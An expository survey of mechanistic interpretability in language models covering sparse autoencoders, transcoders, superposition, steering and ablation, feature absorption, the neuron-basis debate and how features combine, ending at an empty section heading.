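# How interpretable features in language model activations combine, and when coherent behaviour breaks down

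## Activations, directions and sparse features

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model can answer "Austin" without writing "Texas". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Internal patterns that stand for Dallas activate patterns that stand for Texas, and these combine with patterns for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin".

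Researchers call such patterns features. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find them and work out what a model computes with them. Finding one feature explains little, because each word of output depends on many. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind the Dallas result, reports on the order of a hundred active features at each position in the text. Whether the output is a sound answer, a rhymed line or nonsense depends on how those features add together and affect one another.

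### What a model holds at each position

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, special characters) and outputs one new token at a time. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer of the model reads from and adds to. The list has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the value of that list at one layer and one position. A list of numbers is also a point in a space with that many dimensions, so researchers describe activations using lengths, angles and directions.

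At the start the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token. Each layer then computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on this additive structure. At any depth,

h = embedding of the token + sum of the outputs of all layers so far

Each layer's output therefore stays available to every later layer unless a later component deletes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by reading an earlier layer's output and adding its negative.

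The model has two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between positions. Each has several heads, and a head takes information from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a position. Each contains thousands of simple units called neurons, which respond to patterns in the residual stream at that position and add their output to it. In the Dallas prompt, the model has to produce its answer at the word "is", which has nothing to do with Texas, so attention must bring the relevant information there from earlier in the sentence.

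After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. With no layers between the embedding and the unembedding, a model could only guess each token from the one before it, for example "Obama" after "Barack", so it needs layers to use any earlier context.

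### Directions, and two ways to find one

A direction is a line in activation space, and how far an activation lies along it measures how strongly the model represents something. If h is the activation and v̂ is a vector of length 1 pointing along the line, the measurement is the dot product h · v̂, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries.

The simplest way to get a direction needs two sets of prompts, one with the concept in question and one without:

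v = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

The subtraction should cancel whatever the prompts share. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, used 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. It found this difference in means to be among the best methods for detecting whether a text contains a concept.

If the two sets also differ in topic, style or length, the direction reflects that difference too. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) created this problem deliberately in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten concepts, they assembled data in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from a single cluster of topics, then computed directions by subtracting the average over all concepts from the average for one. The result pointed largely towards the topic, and its cosine similarity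 with the topic direction reached 0.849 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). When they used it to steer a model's output towards the concept, it scored 46 per cent lower than a direction computed from balanced data. Subtracting the topic component restored the score.

Even with balanced data, a direction found in one setting may fail in another, for example when harmful requests are phrased as role-play instead of plain questions. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, give two possible reasons. The direction may have captured something that merely accompanied the concept in the original prompts. Or the model may encode the concept differently in the new setting, so that no single direction is right. For the second case, they propose a shared direction plus a correction for each setting.

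Both versions require the researcher to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, in two steps:

a = f(E h + b)  (encoding)

ĥ = D a + c  (decoding)

Here h is the activation and a is a longer list, with one number for each entry in the dictionary. E and D are tables of weights and b and c are offsets, all of which the network learns. The function f sets negative or small values to zero, so most entries of a are zero on any given input. Each column of D is a direction. If dᵢ is the i-th column, decoding amounts to ĥ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with only a handful of terms that count. Training looks for the weights that minimise

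‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(a)

over a large collection of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, S(a), is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and the number λ sets the exchange rate between the two. With λ at zero the network has no reason to use few features. With λ very high it uses so few that the reconstruction loses detail. The simplest penalty is the sum of the entries of a. Ameisen and colleagues used one that levels off for large values, which makes it closer to a count of active features.

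A feature is a direction, usually from a dictionary of this sort, that is active on few inputs and appears to stand for one thing. That meaning is an interpretation, because the dictionary is trained without labels for what its features mean. People or other models label each feature afterwards, based on the texts on which it is most active and the output words it makes more likely. In the best-known case, from 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing it made the model write more about the bridge.

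A transcoder uses the same two equations with a different target. It takes an MLP layer's input, and ĥ has to match the layer's output. An SAE feature records that something is present in an activation, while a transcoder feature replaces part of the layer's computation by detecting a certain pattern in the input and adding a certain vector to the output. This makes transcoders well suited to tracing how one feature leads to another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used a separate transcoder for each MLP layer. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer version with 30 million features. A feature of this kind takes its input at a single layer but helps to reconstruct what the MLPs write there and at every later layer. Neither kind reproduces the model exactly, and whether the model computes with these same features is a separate question.

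### The claims underneath: linearity and superposition

All of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reduce it to two claims. A model represents several concepts together by adding their vectors, and it represents the intensity of a concept by the length of its vector. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) also makes the first claim, describing the hidden state as the sum of the vectors of the concepts it encodes.

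The idea that models store features as directions goes back at least to 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly matched the difference between "man" and "woman". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its current form and a reason to expect it. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a feature that lies along a direction in a single step, whereas a feature stored in a more complicated form would take several layers to extract. The claim is only about how features are stored, and the computation that takes a model from the text to "this is about Texas" can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

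Evidence for the linear representation hypothesis accumulated quickly, but some results seemed not to fit it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study of a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear readouts recovered whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers tested instead whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The network did represent the board linearly, but not in the terms the researchers had first thought of. Other representations do not turn out to be linear when the question is changed. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks, an older design, store a token's position in nested shells.

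In 2024 Lewis Smith separated a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis (all features are linear directions) from a weak one (some are). The counterexamples refute the strong version. Lee and colleagues point out that nothing can refute the weak version, since a defender can always reply that a failing feature was not one of the linear ones. They propose that anyone making such a claim specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and whether the claim concerns how a representation forms or how it is used. A readout can show that the information is present, but only changing the activation can show that the model's output depends on it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses. Work on how features combine can start from the weak version, provided that someone checks it for the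 features being studied.

The second claim is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but a model seems to need far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that models represent more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, whose number grows exponentially with n. This causes interference, an error in reading one feature when others with overlapping directions are active. Interference is low if features are sparse, because they are then seldom active at the same time.

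"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

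Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how much of this applies to real models. Real models are at least under pressure to use superposition. Elhage and colleagues estimated in 2021 that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the residual stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still considered it an open question whether superposition is fundamentally right or just a useful way to think. Superposition is still the reason for using sparse dictionaries, because older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions.

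### Steering, ablation and swap

Three ways of changing an activation recur throughout the research. Steering adds a direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv̂

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

Ablating a dictionary feature means setting its activation aᵢ to zero. Lindsey and colleagues often set activations to a negative multiple of their original value instead, which is closer to steering away from a concept than to deleting it.

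A swap replaces the representation of one concept with that of another. The formula comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

The columns of V are the two directions. Multiplying the activation by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each direction in the activation, even if the directions are not orthogonal. σ then swaps the two amounts, and the rest of the activation does not change.

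A made-up activation, h = (4, 1, 2), shows how the operations differ. The first number measures soccer, the second rugby and the third everything else. Steering towards rugby with α = 3 gives (4, 4, 2), so both sports are strongly present. Ablating soccer gives (0, 1, 2), which leaves no sport strongly present. Swapping the two gives (1, 4, 2), which resembles an activation the model might have produced if it had started from rugby. In the actual experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. It answered "Soccer" before the swap and "Rugby" after it.

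### Four meanings of coherence

Researchers often report that an intervention left a model's output coherent or made it incoherent. "Coherent" covers at least four properties, and output can lack any one of them while keeping the other three. The examples below are invented answers to the question "Which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

| Property | An answer that lacks only this |
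|---|---|
| Fluency | "Dallas in Texas is, capital of Texas it Austin be." |
| Relevance to the question | "Dallas has hot summers and excellent barbecue." |
| Agreement among the steps of a task | "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin. The answer is therefore Houston." |
| Constancy of character | "Austin. Look it up yourself next time." (from an assistant that has been courteous for ten questions) |

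Each sentence of the Houston answer is grammatical and on topic, but the sentences do not fit together. The fault in the rude answer is apparent only to someone who has read the earlier conversation. The four tests do not check for truth, so an answer that places Dallas in Ohio and then names Columbus passes all of them.

Most steering studies measure the first two. In AxBench, another language model scores each output 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for relevance to the instruction and for how well the text includes the target concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, describes the fluency score as a check for correct English. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which gives low scores extra weight. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero anywhere gives zero. Human readers seem to agree with such judges, at least on rankings, since 23 raters who scored 296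 outputs for Xenos and colleagues ranked the steering methods in the same order as the model did. But no part of the score measures whether the steps in an answer agree with each other, so the Houston answer could get full marks for fluency and relevance.

Hanna and Ameisen come closer to testing agreement. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the right verb depends on a number that comes after it. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number and still produce "there are 1 dog". This error violates both agreement and fluency, so the two properties sometimes fail together. On constancy, Xenos and colleagues steered models through 20-turn conversations. Their method kept a joint score for concept and fluency at 80 per cent, while other steering methods drifted. The researchers imposed the concept in that test, so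 it is an imperfect stand-in for a character that the model displays by default.

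## Are the features researchers find the units the model uses?

Any account of how features combine assumes that the features are the right parts to begin with. A dictionary that divides the computation in the wrong places will still return tidy-looking combinations, and some of them will be products of the dictionary. The argument that sparse dictionaries find the right parts has four premises:

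1. An activation is a sum of a few directions, each standing for one thing.
2. A network trained to rebuild activations from few entries will find those directions.
3. The model's later layers respond to the same directions.
4. The model's own neurons are no substitute, because each one mixes unrelated concepts.

Until recently, most researchers assumed that neurons could not be interpreted, which gave them a reason to look for other units that could be.

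### Splitting and absorption

Spelling is a good test of whether training finds the right directions, because researchers know the correct answers in advance. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked the small model Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a given word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights form a direction, and then looked for the dictionary feature closest to that direction.

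One dictionary had two features for the letter L, one for words with a lowercase l and one for words with a capital. This is an example of feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary often has several in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting much of a problem, since both features are easy to find. But it means that the number of features a researcher finds depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the model.

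Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" but stayed at zero on the word "short". Its F1 score was 0.81 (the score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). A different feature, for "short", "SHORT" and other variants, was active instead. Its direction overlapped with the S probe only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as strongly active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating it had a far larger effect on the model's answer for "short" than ablating any other feature. When the researchers first removed the S component from it, ablating the rest had no significant effect. They call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

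The sparsity penalty causes it. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activation on "short" is then s + t, and two different dictionaries can rebuild it perfectly:

| Dictionary entries | What is active on "short" | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| s and t | both entries, at 1 each | 2 |
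| s and (s + t)/√2 | the second entry only, at √2 | 1.41 |

The absorbing dictionary is cheaper every time "short" appears and costs the same on every other S word. It needs no extra entries.

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a setting like this, where one feature never occurs without another. They also observed absorption in an SAE trained on artificial data. The data was made from four features with known directions, one present in 25 per cent of inputs and the others in 5 per cent each. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. But when one of the rare features occurred only with the common one, the SAE's entry for the common feature stopped firing whenever that rare feature was present.

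They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language model SAEs they tested, and varying the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that its concept is absent. Someone who relies on a feature to flag deceptive behaviour could miss the cases that a more specific feature has absorbed.

### Is "red square" one feature or two?

Absorption happens when one concept implies another. "Red" and "square" do not imply each other, but the same penalty can favour merging them. By the arithmetic above, the penalty for a red square is 2 with separate entries for colour and shape and 1.41 with a single entry for red squares. Merging takes more entries, since ten colours and ten shapes need 20 entries if kept separate and 100 if combined. It is therefore worthwhile when the dictionary has spare entries and the combinations are common.

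Researchers tried this on a toy network with two pairs of features. Each input contained one feature from each pair, like a colour and a shape, and the network had to fit all four features into two dimensions. SAEs trained on its activations mostly learned the combinations. When the two features in an input always had the same intensity, only one of five training runs found even a single original feature. When the intensities varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. The sparsity penalty is lower for the combinations in this case too, but only slightly. For intensities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it averages 1 with the original directions and about 0.94 with the combined ones.

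This may not be a mistake. When the intensities are equal, every data point lies on one of two diagonals, and the diagonals are the combinations. Nothing in the activations singles out the four features the researchers had in mind. Critics made this objection at the time, and one of the researchers accepted it.

Whether a feature is a unit the language model uses depends on how later components respond to it. If a later component responds to red things of any shape, a dictionary that lists only red squares, red circles and so on hides this. A model may also use both specific and general features at once. Suppose it stores a thousand animals as mixtures of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. One later component could respond to elephants and another to anything large, each reading its own direction. No ordinary dictionary can list all 1,050 directions at their true strengths, because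 its active entries have to add up to the activation, and "elephant" plus all the attributes of an elephant would add up to twice that.

### Features that fire together

Features listed separately in a dictionary can also belong together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom recorded which SAE features were active on the same tokens in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. If features were independent, one active on 10 per cent of tokens and another active on 5 per cent would be active together on 0.5 per cent. Many pairs were active together much less often than independence would predict, and some much more often. The researchers linked features that were often active together, dropped the weak links and examined the remaining clusters.

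One cluster of features in Gemma was active on the word "of" in phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". A central feature was active in every case, and the others marked the kind of quantity. When the "some of" feature was stronger than the "all of" feature, the text tended to have a phrase like "many of", and when it was weaker, a phrase like "almost all of". Together, the features map a small shared space of quantities, with each phrase at its own position. Most of the features made sense individually, but a researcher who looked at only one could not tell "many of" from "almost all of".

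The clusters became smaller and rarer in wider dictionaries, and Clarke and colleagues suggest that they are specific to small SAEs with coarse features. That may be right, but a wide dictionary also has room for a separate "almost all of" entry, and the sparsity penalty favours having one. The cluster would then disappear even if the model still combined two components.

### Positions on a curve

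A single direction can represent a simple progression, such as the one from "some" to "all", but other concepts need more than one. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that the days of the week form a circle in language model activations, as do the months. They call such a feature irreducible, meaning roughly that it cannot be split into one-dimensional features that vary independently or never occur together.

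In an idealised version, day number d sits at the point (cos θ, sin θ), where θ = d × 360°/7. Adding strengths gives odd results here. Monday's vector plus Wednesday's vector points exactly at Tuesday, with 1.25 times the normal length. All seven days add up to zero. It is the angle that identifies the day, so "two days later" is a rotation by φ ≈ 103°, whatever the starting day:

(x, y) → (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ)

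For a fixed φ, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, which a layer can compute easily. If the number of days also varies with the text, the model has to multiply the coordinates of one quantity by those of the other, which adding vectors in the residual stream cannot do. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that these models use them for calendar arithmetic.

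Counting characters is a more complicated case. Plain text often has lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model that continues such text has to predict where each line ends, even though it receives tokens rather than individual characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* published in October 2025, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Dictionary features cover overlapping stretches of the curve, so a few neighbouring features are active at once. If one feature peaks at a count of 35 and the next at 45, equal activity in both means a single count of about 40.

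Attention heads estimate how much room is left by rotating the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the two line up when the end of the line is near. The model then represents the remaining room and the length of the next word along perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary separates the words that fit from those that do not. In a dictionary, all this appears as a family of features that switch on and off in turn. That description is accurate, but it does not show the rotation, which acts on the whole curve.

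### What later layers respond to

Linear methods can still work on curved features. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, notes that a linear readout can recover the day from the circle. Hewitt's own experiment challenges the idea that a direction has one meaning. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, with writing with negative sentiment as one of the tasks. If the vector's length represented intensity, a longer vector would produce more of the same behaviour, but it produced a different behaviour.

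Hewitt optimised the vector to have this property, so the result does not show that features behave this way in ordinary use. Hewitt anticipates this objection and answers that nobody has defined what makes an SAE feature or a difference in means more natural than an optimised vector. A direction might count as natural if the model produces activations along it, at the strength in question, when it reads ordinary text. But someone would have to check that for every feature and strength.

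A blunter test is to run the model on the dictionary's reconstruction of its activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing the residual stream at a single layer with the reconstruction from one of the best SAEs of the time. The model's next-token prediction usually fell to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, thought this was true but said that the conversion into compute is hard to get right. SAEs have changed since then, and the exact figure matters less than the drop itself, which shows that those dictionaries left out some information that later layers needed.

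### The case for neurons

Describing a model in terms of its neurons leaves nothing out, because neurons are part of the model. Each neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. Researchers looked for other units because a single neuron often fires on inputs that seem to have nothing in common.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether that makes neurons a bad basis for tracing computations. They used sentences that call for a singular or plural verb, such as "The parents", which Llama 3.1 8B should continue with "are" and not "is". They ranked the neurons by estimated influence on this choice, kept the top ones as the circuit C and set all the others to their average activation. They then calculated

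faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with all activations set to their averages. A circuit with the same m as the intact model scores 1. Circuits of about 200 neurons scored close to 1, so they were about as small as circuits built from SAE features.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than SAE features because they used the MLP layer's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Circuits made of the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from that output. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

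Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas question, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, among them "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which match the groups of features that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's answer in line with the group's supposed role. Across 50 questions of this kind, adjusting a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The agreement between two methods applied to two models is striking, but Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand, and the role of the other 234 is less clear.

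Neurons that fire on unrelated inputs can be easier to understand by looking at what they add. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) does this with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which gives each vocabulary word a direction that, averaged over contexts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

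*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, makes the boldest version of the claim. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

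Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to neurons growing offshoots during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, someone who counts "iy" and "do it yourself" as two things will get a lower percentage from the same neurons.

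A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLP blocks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short description of a neuron, another model was 95 per cent accurate at telling passages where the neuron fires from random text. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles.

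### Why some researchers still want dictionaries

Even if every neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger models have many more neurons. Tigges and colleagues had also left one block untouched, an expert that processes every token. With this block included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent.

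By comparison, the transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues has about a hundred active features at each position. The ratio between the two figures means little, because they come from different models and different standards of accuracy. But they do show why someone who wants to follow a computation step by step would accept a dictionary's errors. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky and Chlenski) gives a related reason for using transcoders. An SAE feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and tracing it through all of them can produce circuits too large to work with. A transcoder replaces these neurons with a single feature.

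Arora and colleagues themselves say that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to cluster neurons and describe the clusters. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons are generally related to the fact. So researchers who favour neurons as the units also need to group them, but their groups have the advantage of consisting of parts the model certainly has.

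The choice of test text also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problematic behaviour in situations nobody foresaw. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may not hold in such situations.

Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers are studying different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, neurons are a reasonable unit for what MLP layers compute. The residual stream has no neurons of its own and also carries what attention heads write, so researchers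 who study a plan or a persona there still need a way to find directions.

Some of those directions could still come from neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered with the fixed vectors that neurons add to the residual stream, and this worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

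Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to decompose models fully into interpretable components. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now gives more weight to present-day safety work and to descriptions at other levels of abstraction. Such descriptions can rest on the more modest claim that changing a direction predictably changes the model's behaviour, whether or not that direction is one of the model's elementary parts.

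## Adding directions together, and how they interfere

The simplest way for two directions to combine is addition. Suppose an activation contains one feature at strength a along the direction u and another at strength b along v, where u and v both have length 1:

h = a u + b v

A later component that reads the first feature by taking the dot product with u gets

u · h = a (u · u) + b (u · v) = a + b cos(u, v)

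The term b cos(u, v) is the interference. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular. With a cosine of 0.2, the size of the error depends on the strength of the second feature:

| Strength of first feature (a) | Strength of second feature (b) | Reading along u |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 0 | 10 | 2 |

In the last row the first feature is absent, but the reading is 2. A component that ignores readings below 2.5 would avoid this mistake but would also miss a real signal of 2. With a cosine of −0.2, the second feature lowers the reading instead, so a first feature at strength 2 gives a reading of 0 when the second is at strength 10.

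The component does not have to read along u, however. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the direction that represents a feature from the direction that a later component uses to read it. In the example, the component could use

r = (u − 0.2 v) / 0.96

Then r · u = 1 and r · v = 0, so reading along r recovers a exactly. Features can therefore overlap without interfering, as long as each reading direction is perpendicular to the directions of the other features. However, r is longer than u, so it amplifies whatever else is in the activation. When the cosine between u and v is 0.2, r is 2 per cent longer than u, but at 0.9 it is 2.3 times as long.

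When there are more features than dimensions, the direction used to read one feature can't avoid overlapping with all the others. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m features are active at once, linear reading needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly as k² log m. Doubling the number of features active at once therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions needed, while the total number of features has little effect because the requirement grows only with its logarithm.

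### Fifty features at once

If the directions are random, the typical error is easy to calculate. The squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d. When k other features are active at strength 1, their errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel, and the variances add up to k/d. The typical error is the square root of that:

noise ≈ √(k/d)

With 50 active features and 4,096 dimensions, the typical error is 0.11, so a feature at strength 1 stands out clearly. But in a dictionary with a million inactive features, about three will have readings above 0.5 by chance. Unequal strengths make the interference worse, since a single feature at strength 10 causes a typical error of 10/√4096 ≈ 0.16, more than the 50 features at strength 1 cause together.

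Models learn features from data in which some things occur together, so real features are not random. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The networks placed "Christmas" near "December", so the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". This is interference by the formula above, but it usually helps because the two words tend to appear together. In a passage that mentions every month, the months' contributions to the reading for "Christmas" cancel out.

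Such arrangements can also recur across training runs, depending on the data. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes toy models trained ten times on each of several kinds of data. The angles between particular features were only weakly correlated from one run to the next when the inputs were uncorrelated (about 0.17), but strongly correlated when all the inputs were correlated (between 0.80 and 0.92).

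The square-root formula fails for related features because their errors don't cancel. If all fifty active features had a cosine of 0.05 with u, the total error would be 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, over twenty times the figure for random directions.

Overlap seems to matter in full-sized models too. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, using only cases where the model could answer both parts separately. They recorded activations for "author of 1984" and "birth year of George Orwell", subtracted the average for similar prompts, and measured how much the results overlapped. Llama-3.2-3B was less accurate on the combined questions when the overlap was larger, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions. They found a similar pattern for facts asked in different languages. The overlap may not cause the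 errors, since questions whose two parts resemble each other may be hard for other reasons. However, they measured overlap using only the separate parts, before the model had seen the combined question.

### Combining a concept with a relation

A stricter test is to change two things inside a model and check whether it gives the answer the combination implies. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They gave the model prompts that pair a concept with a relation, such as China with "capital city", and looked for groups of features that represent each concept and each relation.

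They took the five most active SAE features at each token in every layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 over the prompt. They then discarded features that are active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text, which left several clusters per prompt. When they ablated the clusters one at a time, two or three typically had a much larger effect on the output than the rest. From these, they picked by hand the modules for each concept and relation.

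They then asked questions in a different format, ablated the modules for what the question was about and amplified others. Asked for the capital of China, the model normally answers "Beijing". With the China module ablated and the Nigeria module amplified, it answered "Abuja". Replacing "capital" with "language" gave "Chinese", and making both changes gave "English", which is Nigeria's official language. The success rates for all three tasks were:

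| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency and language of 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words into three languages | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Five transformations of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

If the two changes succeeded or failed independently, both would work in 0.96 × 0.93 = 89 per cent of the country questions, which is almost exactly what happened. For translation, the same calculation gives 74 per cent, but the actual rate was lower, so combining the changes made them somewhat less reliable. With verbs, almost all the successes came from asking for the first letter, which worked 79 per cent of the time. Steering towards a synonym worked 2 per cent of the time, and steering towards an antonym or the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that synonyms depend too much on context for a module that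 simply promotes certain words to produce them. In some failures, the model mixed the original request with the new one. For example, when they tried to turn a request for the antonym of "break" into a request to capitalise "include", the model answered "Exclude", the capitalised antonym of "include".

Using only the most influential feature from each module lowered the success rate for combined changes on country questions from 90 to 75 per cent. The modules were also fairly specific. Ablating country modules left accuracy on the other two tasks at 93 per cent or higher, but ablating verb modules reduced accuracy on every task to between 63 and 73 per cent.

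These rates are probably close to a best case. The researchers chose country modules partly because ablating them changed the output in the expected way, and for verbs they used separate modules for each prompt. Most country modules start in the first layer, while the relation modules are concentrated in later layers, so combining the changes is not the same as adding two vectors in one place.

### Adding several steering vectors

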